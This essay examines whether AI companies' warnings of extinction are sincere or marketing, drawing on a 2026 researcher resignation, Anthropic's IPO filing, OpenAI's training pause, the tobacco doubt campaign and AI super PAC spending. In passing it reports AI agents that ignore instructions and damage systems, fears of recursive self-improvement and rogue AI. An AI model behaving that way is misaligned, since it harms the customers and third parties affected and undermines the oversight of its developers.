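### From criti-hype to the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 post called "You're Doing It Wrong". He was complaining about critics who took companies' inflated claims at face value and merely turned the promised wonders into horrors. The introduction to a later Vice podcast interview with him, which also covered AI, described criti-hype as a kind of doomerism that people spread "when they're selling something". *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) goes further, defining it as exaggerated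 self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. The accusation has moved from gullible critics to calculating sellers, and it now needs evidence of motive as well as evidence that the technology is weaker than claimed.

The second accusation follows an earlier argument about social media. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who argued that alarm about disinformation on Facebook supported the company's sales pitch. Advertisers want a platform that can change people's minds, and the critics were telling them that Facebook had one. Techdirt also quotes Brian Merchant, then a Los Angeles Times columnist, who applied the idea to OpenAI. He wrote that scaring customers off doesn't matter "when what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises."

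The comparison with Facebook is weaker than it looks, because critics thought Facebook could manipulate its users, while its paying customers were advertisers. An advertiser could hear about the danger and see only an opportunity, but a customer who believes that AI may cause human extinction is also a potential victim.

James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, extended the charge from sales to political power. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that executives who warn of catastrophe cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous capital and little oversight. The story also helps justify their companies' valuations, because investors may not apply normal business measures to a company that claims to be building humanity's last invention.

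O'Sullivan's best evidence is OpenAI's conduct in November 2023, when its board tried to fire Altman over concerns about his candor. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and the board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's purpose was never to save humanity. The episode shows that the board could not restrain Altman, but it is weaker evidence of what the employees believed. Someone who feared extinction could still have thought OpenAI safer under Altman than if the company fell apart.

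Regulation is also a problem for O'Sullivan's argument. He says talk of superintelligence helps companies avoid it, but he complains that the same talk has drawn governments' attention to speculative future systems. One of his examples is a US executive order that put its strongest obligations on developers of the largest models, the companies whose leaders gave the warnings. He could reply that laws on workplace surveillance would cost these companies more, but he doesn't show that they would.

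In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues without alleging bad faith that a warning can be both alarm and advertisement, "intentional or not". AI companies need vast amounts of money for a business model that is still speculative, and warnings can help them raise it because nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. Serazio writes that an AI capable of that could surely also handle smaller tasks, such as answering some of your email.

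Serazio's own research makes this argument less convincing when applied to consumers. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. In the commercials he describes, AI organizes book clubs and writes children's fan letters. Companies control what their advertisements say, so if fear of extinction sold subscriptions, some advertisements would probably mention it. Any sales pitch based on that fear must be aimed mainly at investors.

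In April 2026, Altman made this accusation against Anthropic, a competitor. Amodei had repeated his warning that AI could cause a "serious employment crisis" just after the company unveiled Mythos Preview and gave only a few partners access to it. Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and added that doomerism hadn't helped, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. Altman stood to gain if customers discounted what Anthropic said about its model, and O'Sullivan had accused him of similar marketing four months earlier.

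Still, Altman had a point about jobs. An employer who hears that AI will replace office workers may see a way to cut payroll, and workers may respond to the same warning by learning to use the product. Axios cites a 20-year-old student at the University of North Carolina who feels that she has to learn AI to compete for work, even if it conflicts with her ethics. A warning of extinction gives nobody a similar reason to buy, because subscribers would die too. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) mocks the message by imagining a microwave whose maker admits that it will leave the buyer unable to work and might well do worse.

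### Can a warning make a product more attractive?

The argument holds only if some listeners want a thing more because they have heard that it is dangerous. In a Mint opinion column, a writer who has published a book on persuasion offers a possible explanation. He or she argues that people pay more attention to bad news than to good, and that every story about AI's destructive power reinforces a message about its power "at a non-conscious level". The first claim is easy to accept, but the second needs its own evidence, because a warning can hold people's attention and still put them off.

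"Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit", a 1996 paper by Brad Bushman and Angela Stack, tested whether warning labels on violent television programs attract viewers, like forbidden fruit, or repel them, like tainted fruit. The labels increased interest in the programs. Critics of AI companies are therefore describing a real effect when they say that a warning can work as an advertisement.

The experiments on warning labels are weak evidence about how investors respond to a share offering. Some viewers want the violence that a label discloses, but few people want a product that might escape its owner's control. Viewers can also take a label as an instruction not to watch, and people sometimes want a thing because they have been told not to have it. Warnings about AI rarely include advice to stop using chatbots. A viewer who chooses a program also risks an evening at most, while a pension fund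 that buys shares has analysts and lawyers to assess what the danger would do to its money. The experiments best support the argument in the case of a curious person who tries a chatbot after reading a frightening headline. A better test for investors would ask what they would pay for the same company with and without its warnings.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that the people building AI sincerely fear it "could kill us all" before 2030, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

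Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right about what people there believed, in comments quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought the risk from present models was low but worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

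Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent the time on alignment (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

The Mint columnist thought all this looked like preparation for the share offerings. In the columnist's view, stories of runaway agents advertised what AI could do, and its makers, by confessing first, presented themselves as the people best placed to control it. The columnist compares them to arsonists who offer to be firefighters. Jones, writing for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, complains that Coxon gave no evidence, that the percentages were suspiciously round, and that journalists repeated them without asking where they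 came from.

The complaint about evidence is fair, but the theory about the share offerings doesn't fit the details well. The Mint column claims that the people shaping the story protect every listing by not blaming any particular company. But Coxon blamed two companies by name, and Hubinger told the public that his employer had no plan for the main danger it was approaching. That statement could put off the investors the company hopes to attract.

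Coxon's finances also count against the theory. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months with no vested shares, because employees must stay for six before their shares vest. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* adds that he still holds stock in OpenAI, which gives him a stake in the industry. But he accused OpenAI of taking the danger less seriously than Anthropic did, and he suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would hurt the value of both companies.

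Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and are more afraid in private. If he is right, their public warnings understate what they believe, whereas a publicity campaign would overstate it. This is one man's account of private conversations, although Hubinger's reply supports part of it. Both men also said that current models can't cause extinction (International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Coxon saying so to CNN). We would expect a salesman to talk up his current product, though a defender of the marketing argument can answer that investors are buying future models.

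### What a publicity motive and a sincere belief predict

One resignation can't settle whether a whole industry's warnings are marketing. A broader test is to ask how warnings made for publicity would differ from sincere ones.

| Question | If publicity is the motive | If belief is the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Who warns? | People with shares or products to sell | Also academics, former employees and others with no product |
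| When did they start? | When they had something to sell | When the idea persuaded them, whether or not they had a product |
| What rules do they invite? | Mild rules, or rules that hurt rivals more | Rules that would restrict their own work |
| What do they give up? | Less than the publicity is worth | Money, time or position |
| What do they tell investors? | That the danger proves the product's power | That the danger could harm the investment too |

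On the first two questions, the evidence favors the view that the people giving these warnings believe them. O'Sullivan, who thinks the warnings serve the companies, traces the idea of machines that improve themselves to the mathematicians John von Neumann in the 1950s and I. J. Good in the 1960s. Yudkowsky and his circle developed it long before companies could sell chatbots, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wide audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. He had no AI product to advertise then, although he did need to fund OpenAI, which he and others founded as a nonprofit that year.

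Academics and activists who warn about AI also have interests. O'Sullivan points out that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to calculate how to do the most good, have funded much of the research on AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that safety groups have been recruiting online content creators to spread their warnings. A researcher or video maker might exaggerate to keep that money coming, but this isn't a motive to sell AI. The Inquirer notes that the videos could cause trouble for Silicon Valley-backed political committees, which want to minimize restrictions on the industry.

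This doesn't show that the executives are sincere. A company can use a scholar's sincere fear in a sales pitch, and the age of a belief doesn't explain why somebody repeats it in the month before a share offering. But September's warnings also came soon after the Hugging Face attack, so their timing is consistent with both fear and marketing.

The rules are harder to interpret. Senator Bernie Sanders answered Coxon's posts by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, citing the admissions of "the very people building this technology". A freeze would keep the leading companies in front but also stop the growth that their valuations assume. Amodei's proposal would burden Anthropic less because it depends on everyone else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share registration document as a commitment to host outside evaluators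 whatever its rivals do, but to slow down only if they do too. By his account, Anthropic also tells investors in the document that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the process that frightens Hubinger.

Someone might take this position because they fear that a less careful competitor will win the race, and Coxon says that his colleagues at Anthropic do. A publicist who expects no agreement could take it too, since an offer that nobody will accept doesn't commit the company to anything. Critics also suspect companies of seeking regulatory capture, in the form of rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

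The best place to look for a sales pitch to investors is the registration document that Anthropic filed on 26 October. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 for SpaceX. The length proves little, because companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The content is more useful. Anthropic mostly describes danger as a threat to its business, saying for instance that a serious accident at any AI company could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

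Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot". He worries about extinction and would have liked more on it, but the gap between Hubinger's public reply and the filing is real. If warnings of danger were marketing, they should be strongest in documents written for investors. The filing's treatment may be brief because lawyers wrote most of the text and wanted neither to hide a risk nor to dwell on it. The founders' letter to shareholders fits the marketing argument better, since they write of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good".

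### Training pauses and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies can also show what they believe by giving something up. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had further safeguards. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in safety evaluations (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). The delay was probably expensive. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had the best model on the market at the time and would keep its lead at least until OpenAI released the next version of Astra.

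The marketing argument's fourth step, that companies lose little by issuing warnings, is hard to reconcile with these decisions. But OpenAI had other reasons to make them, including a legal one. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June, and in September he asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that after that filing, OpenAI's spokesman pointed to the training pause. A company that has already stopped can tell a judge that an order is unnecessary. Eight other states sued in October, too late to have caused the pause, although OpenAI's lawyers may have expected more lawsuits.

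OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the pauses. A model that ignores its instructions can damage a customer's systems or somebody else's, and its maker may have to pay for the damage. A company that dismissed the risk of extinction would still have held such a model back. The pauses are therefore decent evidence that OpenAI took its agents' misbehavior seriously, but weak evidence that its leaders fear extinction.

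Altman also signaled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its own share offering while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times. That counts against the idea that the warnings were meant to sell shares. But he may also have had financial reasons to wait, and a company can revive a postponed offering.

### Did the warnings hurt the companies?

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, thinks the potential financial harm to AI companies is enough to rule out the marketing theory. Politicians had used the researchers' warnings to call for hearings and pauses, at a time when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations. The warnings could reduce revenue and spoil the share offerings, he argued, so "if it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure." But he said employees who speak out can benefit through podcast appearances, book deals and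 jobs with lobby groups. This weakens Coxon's claim that he had nothing to gain, though Kantrowitz doesn't think it invalidates the warnings.

Amodei gave a different reply in August, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. His critics had blamed him for the public's poor opinion of AI. He agreed that it was poor but denied that warnings were the main cause. He wrote that ordinary people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades and suspect them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". Some people had urged Anthropic to run a cheerful advertising campaign, but he thought only results, such as curing cancer, would win back trust.

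The two replies don't fit together well. Kantrowitz defends the warnings by saying that they do a lot of commercial damage, and Amodei by saying that they have done little damage to AI's reputation. If Amodei is right, warnings do companies little harm, as the marketing argument assumes. He also has an interest in this answer, because it takes the blame off him. But the advice he turned down is some evidence against the marketing argument, since it came from people who wanted Anthropic to do well and evidently thought that cheerfulness would sell better than fear.

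AI executives' warnings have become evidence in a lawsuit against their companies, a result few marketing departments would want. On 12 November, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, four nonprofit groups sued five AI developers to stop them from building new frontier models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack, and the plaintiffs use the executives' warnings as evidence that the companies knew their products were dangerous. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* lists Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that things go "really, really badly" among those statements.

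Opposition to data centers has also been costly for AI companies, but it is harder to trace to the warnings. Opponents blocked or delayed 48 projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, according to CNBC figures that Axios cites. That was before Coxon resigned, and many people object to data centers because of their noise or demand for electricity. Gizmodo describes the early warnings as both a sales tactic and an earnest prediction, and observes that executives who once begged Congress for regulation later told everyone to calm down. They may have found that fear was bad for business, but there had also been violence by then, which would be enough to explain why they asked for calm.

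Anthropic's share offering did not suffer in any obvious way. The company sold shares at $83, above its range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial offering on record. Trading opened on 19 November at $111.50, and the shares closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Kantrowitz's fear that the warnings would spoil the offering looks exaggerated. But the figures can be used to support either view, since the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all potential shares, against the $2 trillion under discussion in early October (The Tech Portal (2026), in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*).

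A single offering has no comparison group, so nobody can say how much Anthropic would have raised if Coxon and Hubinger had kept quiet. But its revenue growth is enough to explain most of the investors' enthusiasm. Moran reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period a year earlier. Investors could conclude from that thirteenfold increase that the product was powerful, without any warnings about extinction.

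Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised Anthropic would pace its training and take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, without bending to business or political pressure. The pledge goes further than the registration document does on Mowshowitz's reading, and it can be checked. If Anthropic holds back a profitable model while its rivals release theirs, without a lawsuit or accident forcing it to, that would be much better evidence of sincerity than anything it did in September.

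### Benefit, insincerity and falsehood

Someone who calls a warning marketing may mean that it benefits the speaker, that the speaker doesn't believe it, or that it is false. The five-step argument supports only the first claim, and even there the evidence is patchy. Warnings about jobs plausibly help to sell AI to employers. Warnings about extinction may impress some investors, but nobody has measured that effect, and the lawsuits show that these warnings can also harm the speaker.

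People who benefit from a warning may still believe it. Heart surgeons earn more when patients worry about their arteries, but they also believe in heart disease. Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling", his term for solemnly describing the harm their models will do while acting as if they could not prevent it (Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’* traces the term to an article he wrote for the New York Times). But he also thinks sincere belief explains much of what the labs do. The evidence that Coxon is sincere is strong, and the evidence for Hubinger is fairly good. It is weaker for Altman and Amodei, because almost everything they have done in response to the danger also has a legal or commercial explanation.

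Motive has even less to do with whether the warning is true. If an executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, his warning carries no information, and a listener should look for other evidence. Counting the warning as a sign of safety would be a mistake. Jones avoids that mistake. He calls the September predictions criti-hype, but in the same article he describes rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure as a serious risk.

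The same rule applies to people who trust Coxon because he gave up his shares. Giving them up is a reason to think he means what he says, but he could be sincere and wrong, as Salvaggio thinks most people in the field are. Kantrowitz calls the percentages guesswork about systems that don't exist yet, and Hubinger's short reply gave no calculation behind his 10 percent. Hubinger's figure would be no better supported if he had also resigned.

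## Skepticism used as a political tool, from tobacco to AI

People can profit from a warning or a reassurance and still believe it. An investor who calls the danger of AI overblown may want to protect his shares, or he may have studied the arguments and found them weak, and outsiders can rarely tell which. The tobacco industry is the best-known exception, because its internal documents became public and showed that companies had deliberately spread doubt about the harm their product did.

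### How the tobacco strategy worked

The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe the campaign in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In 1953 researchers reported that cigarette tar painted on the skin of mice caused tumors. That December, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton.

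The companies had reason to think the research was sound. Earlier that year Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, had reviewed the medical literature for his employer and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The public did not see his report for decades.

In January 1954, the tobacco companies ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they told the public that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and they promised to pay for research on the question.

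The tobacco companies funded research as part of their campaign, through a committee whose scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who thought cancer was largely inherited. Grants for work on other possible causes of cancer let the companies say that scientists were still looking for the answer. The grants also won the industry friends who might testify for it in court. In 1979 R. J. Reynolds hired Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, to help distribute $45 million for medical research. Much of the work he supported was good science, which made it more useful to the company because the company benefited from the reputations of honest researchers.

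The companies aimed their message at journalists, doctors and politicians more than at the specialists who studied smoking. Hill and Knowlton urged editors to give both sides, and many did so out of a sense of fairness, long after most specialists had made up their minds. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". The companies only had to keep the question open, not prove that cigarettes were safe, because legislators could then put off a decision until the scientists agreed.

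The proof that this was deliberate came in the 1990s, when a paralegal leaked files from the company Brown & Williamson and lawsuits forced the industry to release millions of pages. In 2006 a federal judge drew on such records when she ruled that the companies had defrauded the public. Public statements alone could not have proved intent, because a sincere skeptic could have written most of the "Frank Statement" in 1954.

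A company with a cynical strategy can recruit sincere people, as the campaign did. Seitz and a few other physicists went on to cast doubt on acid rain and global warming, and Oreskes and Conway conclude that hostility to government regulation motivated them more than money did.

### Baum's account of politicized skepticism

Seth Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, asked whether skepticism about AI much smarter than people could also be used politically. His central distinction is between intellectual skepticism, which is doubt voiced to understand a question better, and politicized skepticism, which is doubt voiced in public to achieve something else, such as avoiding a regulation. One sentence can serve both purposes, since a scientist may doubt a claim and also want to protect a grant. A skeptic's purpose doesn't determine whether the skeptic is right. Baum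 allowed that the skeptics might be correct about superintelligence and that politicized skepticism might do good by preventing a bad law, but he expected harm because of its history with other risks.

He saw several reasons why doubt about superintelligence could become a political tool. Large corporations were working toward general AI, and if it proved profitable they would have a strong motive to resist regulation. They would not need to invent doubts, because many computer scientists already had them. The uncertainty is also unusually hard to resolve, since superintelligence does not exist and testing it could be dangerous. Doubt about it could therefore last until somebody builds it, without facing the kind of accumulating evidence that cigarette makers had to dispute.

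Baum thought such a campaign might work better than the earlier ones. Many of the people who know AI best also build it, and he compared this to leaving the study of cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco. Some AI developers also run search engines and social networks, so they can influence what people read in ways no cigarette company could.

He found hints of politicized skepticism among academics, public intellectuals and corporate leaders. The academics had a reputation to protect. Early AI researchers made grand promises, and after the critical Lighthill report of 1973 the British Science Research Council sharply cut its support for the field. Researchers who remember such "AI winters" have a reason to play down superintelligence whether or not it is possible, because another round of disappointed hopes could cost them their funding.

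Baum's example among public intellectuals was the psychologist Steven Pinker. Baum considered Pinker's remarks on superintelligence poorly informed and suspected that they served a broader story about human progress, but he knew of no evidence about Pinker's motives. His corporate examples were Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. One observer had guessed that Zuckerberg wanted people to think of software as tame, though Baum granted that this might be conjecture. The evidence is thin for all three groups.

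He found that in 2018 nobody was running a campaign against fears of superintelligence on anything like the scale of the campaigns over tobacco and climate change. Skeptics were not buying advertisements, and they mostly did not attack the scholars they disagreed with. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had published a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he apologized for it. In a survey of 45 projects to build general AI, only two dismissed concern about the risks.

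Baum also foresaw that a company might do the opposite and voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation. He compared this to "greenwashing", in which polluters advertise their care for the environment. This makes his theory harder to test, because it fits both companies that deny the danger and companies that constantly talk about it.

### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

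Technology investors and executives supplied the money that was missing in 2018 when they launched Leading the Future in August 2025. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. The Washington Post's *Funding battle to influence US politicians and voters over AI* (2025) reported that its backers aimed to "quash a philosophical debate" about the risk of AI overpowering humanity. The phrase is the newspaper's, not the backers'. If it is accurate, the aim fits Baum's definition well, because it was to end the debate rather than to understand it. The group described its aims more mildly, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the launch that it wanted to counter "doomer" voices but supported "sensible guardrails".

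Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to a pro-AI super PAC in 2025, and so did the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to NOTUS. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm is an investor in OpenAI. In the first quarter of 2026, the super PAC took in another $25.2 million, spent $13.4 million and had $51.1 million left, according to its report to the Federal Election Commission (2026). By the end of June it had $31.5 million, after giving $10 million each to two affiliates, Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

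In April the group said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), but the lead committee's reports for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 add up to about $75 million. Pledges and gifts to affiliates may account for the difference. Either way, a large announced total is useful to a group that wants legislators to fear it. Citation Needed, which tracks political money, describes the network as an explicit copy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake raised a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who favored regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties (Sledge, 2026, in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

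The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that makes large AI companies publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* reproduces much of the first advertisement, in which the group accused Bores of wanting "Albany bureaucrats regulating AI" and claimed that his bill would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs, and fail to keep people safe". The group also asked whether he was the right person to be "shaping AI safety for our kids" and called for a single national policy.

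In those lines, the group attacked the regulator but did not deny that AI is dangerous. Saying that a law fails to keep people safe assumes that there is a danger.

It also tied Bores to "groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried", the former cryptocurrency billionaire. Popular Information judged this claim inaccurate in *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement whose organizations Bankman-Fried had supported before his arrest.

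The next advertisement was about immigration. Bores had once worked for Palantir, a data company that has a contract with the federal immigration agency ICE. The narrator said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech" (Wright, *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*). Bores replied that he had never worked on the ICE contract and had quit because of it, and his campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, co-founded Palantir. So a group that wanted lighter rules for AI tried to win votes by alarming people about what a technology company's software could do. In a third advertisement, shown during a televised debate in June, Think Big said corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores (Fortune, 2026).

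Elsewhere the network hardly mentioned AI. Its advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "Trump conservative" and referred only to American technology investment and the race with China (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). American Mission spent about $372,000 airing a pro-Gober advertisement, and he won his primary (The Texas Tribune, 2026). *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the group had planned to talk about whatever was likely to resonate with voters, even if that meant leaving AI out.

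The group's spokesmen did dismiss the danger when talking to reporters. Wright quotes Jesse Hunt warning against policymakers who "fall prey to fringe ideology". Josh Vlasto told City & State that Bores wanted to please his "ideologically motivated doomer supporters". Both men describe people who worry about AI as extremists, and neither says why the worry is mistaken. Their remarks resemble the attacks on character that Baum associated with the most heated campaigns of politicized skepticism.

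Leading the Future's advertisements resemble the tobacco campaign much less, because they mostly changed the subject, while cigarette makers disputed the science. Denial would probably have failed anyway, because most Americans told pollsters in September 2026 that they saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. A campaign to create doubt works best on people who haven't yet heard the bad news or would rather not believe it. Smokers wanted to keep smoking, but many voters already disliked AI.

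A rival network called Public First, which favors stricter regulation, says it spent even more. The totals in this table come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
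| Main known donors | The Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Raised by the fall of 2026 | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spent on the Bores race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Bores lost, even though his side spent nearly twice as much. Leading the Future's better overall record is weak evidence that its money changed results, because many of its candidates held safe seats. Its largest gamble was Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who lost despite more than $4 million in support. Before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He took this as a sign that the groups had noticed how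 unpopular AI had become.

The money may still have kept some lawmakers quiet. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, argued that the purpose was to "intimidate" lawmakers into staying quiet about AI safety (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). Such an effect would be hard to detect, since nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write. But the group behind the spending could not rely even on its own candidates. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, and he supported state AI regulation that its funders opposed (NDTV Profit).

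Election filings also miss part of the spending. Leading the Future gave $5 million to its advocacy arm, Build American AI. In September 2026 a dark-money group, which need not name its donors, said it had $50 million for campaigns in favor of data centers. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) names Andreessen and OpenAI's president among the group's backers. Super PAC filings would also be the wrong place to look for any payments to researchers or commentators to cast doubt on AI risk, like the grants the tobacco committee handed out.

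### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of frightening people to obtain rules that hurt its competitors. He wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation. He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had described his own fear of the systems the company builds.

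Anthropic does support the kind of state laws that Sacks opposes, including New York's and California's, and it competes with other AI companies. But the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it, applied only to AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue, according to Popular Information. It would have exempted smaller startups and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which can afford to write a safety protocol.

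A subtler version of the charge survives this objection. A company that already writes safety protocols loses little when a law requires them, while a rival that has cut corners must spend money to catch up. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous in order to block open-source projects that compete with them. A rule that held developers responsible for whatever strangers did with a downloaded model would burden companies that give models away but spare Anthropic, which keeps its best models on its own servers. The incentive is real, but neither man offers evidence that Anthropic's leaders meant to hurt competitors, and their private beliefs are as hidden as those of the tobacco executives in 1954.

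The same standard applies to Sacks's allies. In September 2025 Andreessen Horowitz published a memo arguing that the Constitution's commerce clause bars states from regulating AI companies. Popular Information found that a leaked draft of a presidential order against state AI laws drew directly on the memo. If shaping government policy in one's own favor is capture, this is a clearer case than anything Sacks mentioned. But the firm published its argument, and courts can judge it on its merits regardless of who paid for it.

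There was friction between the White House and the industry's super PAC. In October 2025 a person familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News that the group's employment of Vlasto, who had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, was "a slap in the face". Relations with the group's donors were warmer. The Brockmans gave $25 million to Trump's own super PAC, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*.

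By 1 September 2026, Trump was warning that communities that reject data centers would end up "backwards and poor", according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, similarly says that Americans will have "far fewer rights" if China takes the lead in AI. Both statements try to make people more afraid of going without AI than of having it, and neither plays down its power. The appeal to fear of China doesn't seem to have worked well in the midterms. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that "beat China" had not resonated at all where it needed to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

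### Politicized alarm

Baum's definition also covers warnings if "doubt" is replaced with "alarm". Politicized alarm is a public warning meant to achieve something other than better understanding, such as passing a law, raising money or damaging a competitor. Like politicized skepticism, it can be sincere, true or both.

Ng writes that oil companies worked for years to create fear of nuclear energy, and that the resulting shortage of nuclear plants led to millions of deaths from air pollution. He cites no documents, so the case is less well established than the one against the cigarette makers. It still shows what politicized alarm would look like at its worst, with an industry exaggerating one danger to protect a more harmful product.

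Anthropic is the most obvious company to suspect of self-interest in AI politics. Scripps News reported that the company had supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the pro-regulation network. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers and staff, so WYSU (2026) described the Bores contest as a case of the industry's rivalries spilling into politics. Anthropic stipulated that its gifts could not be used on elections, but this restricts election spending less than it appears to, because if Anthropic funds a group's other work, the group can spend more of its remaining money on candidates. Some of that remaining money came from unnamed donors, as Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports.

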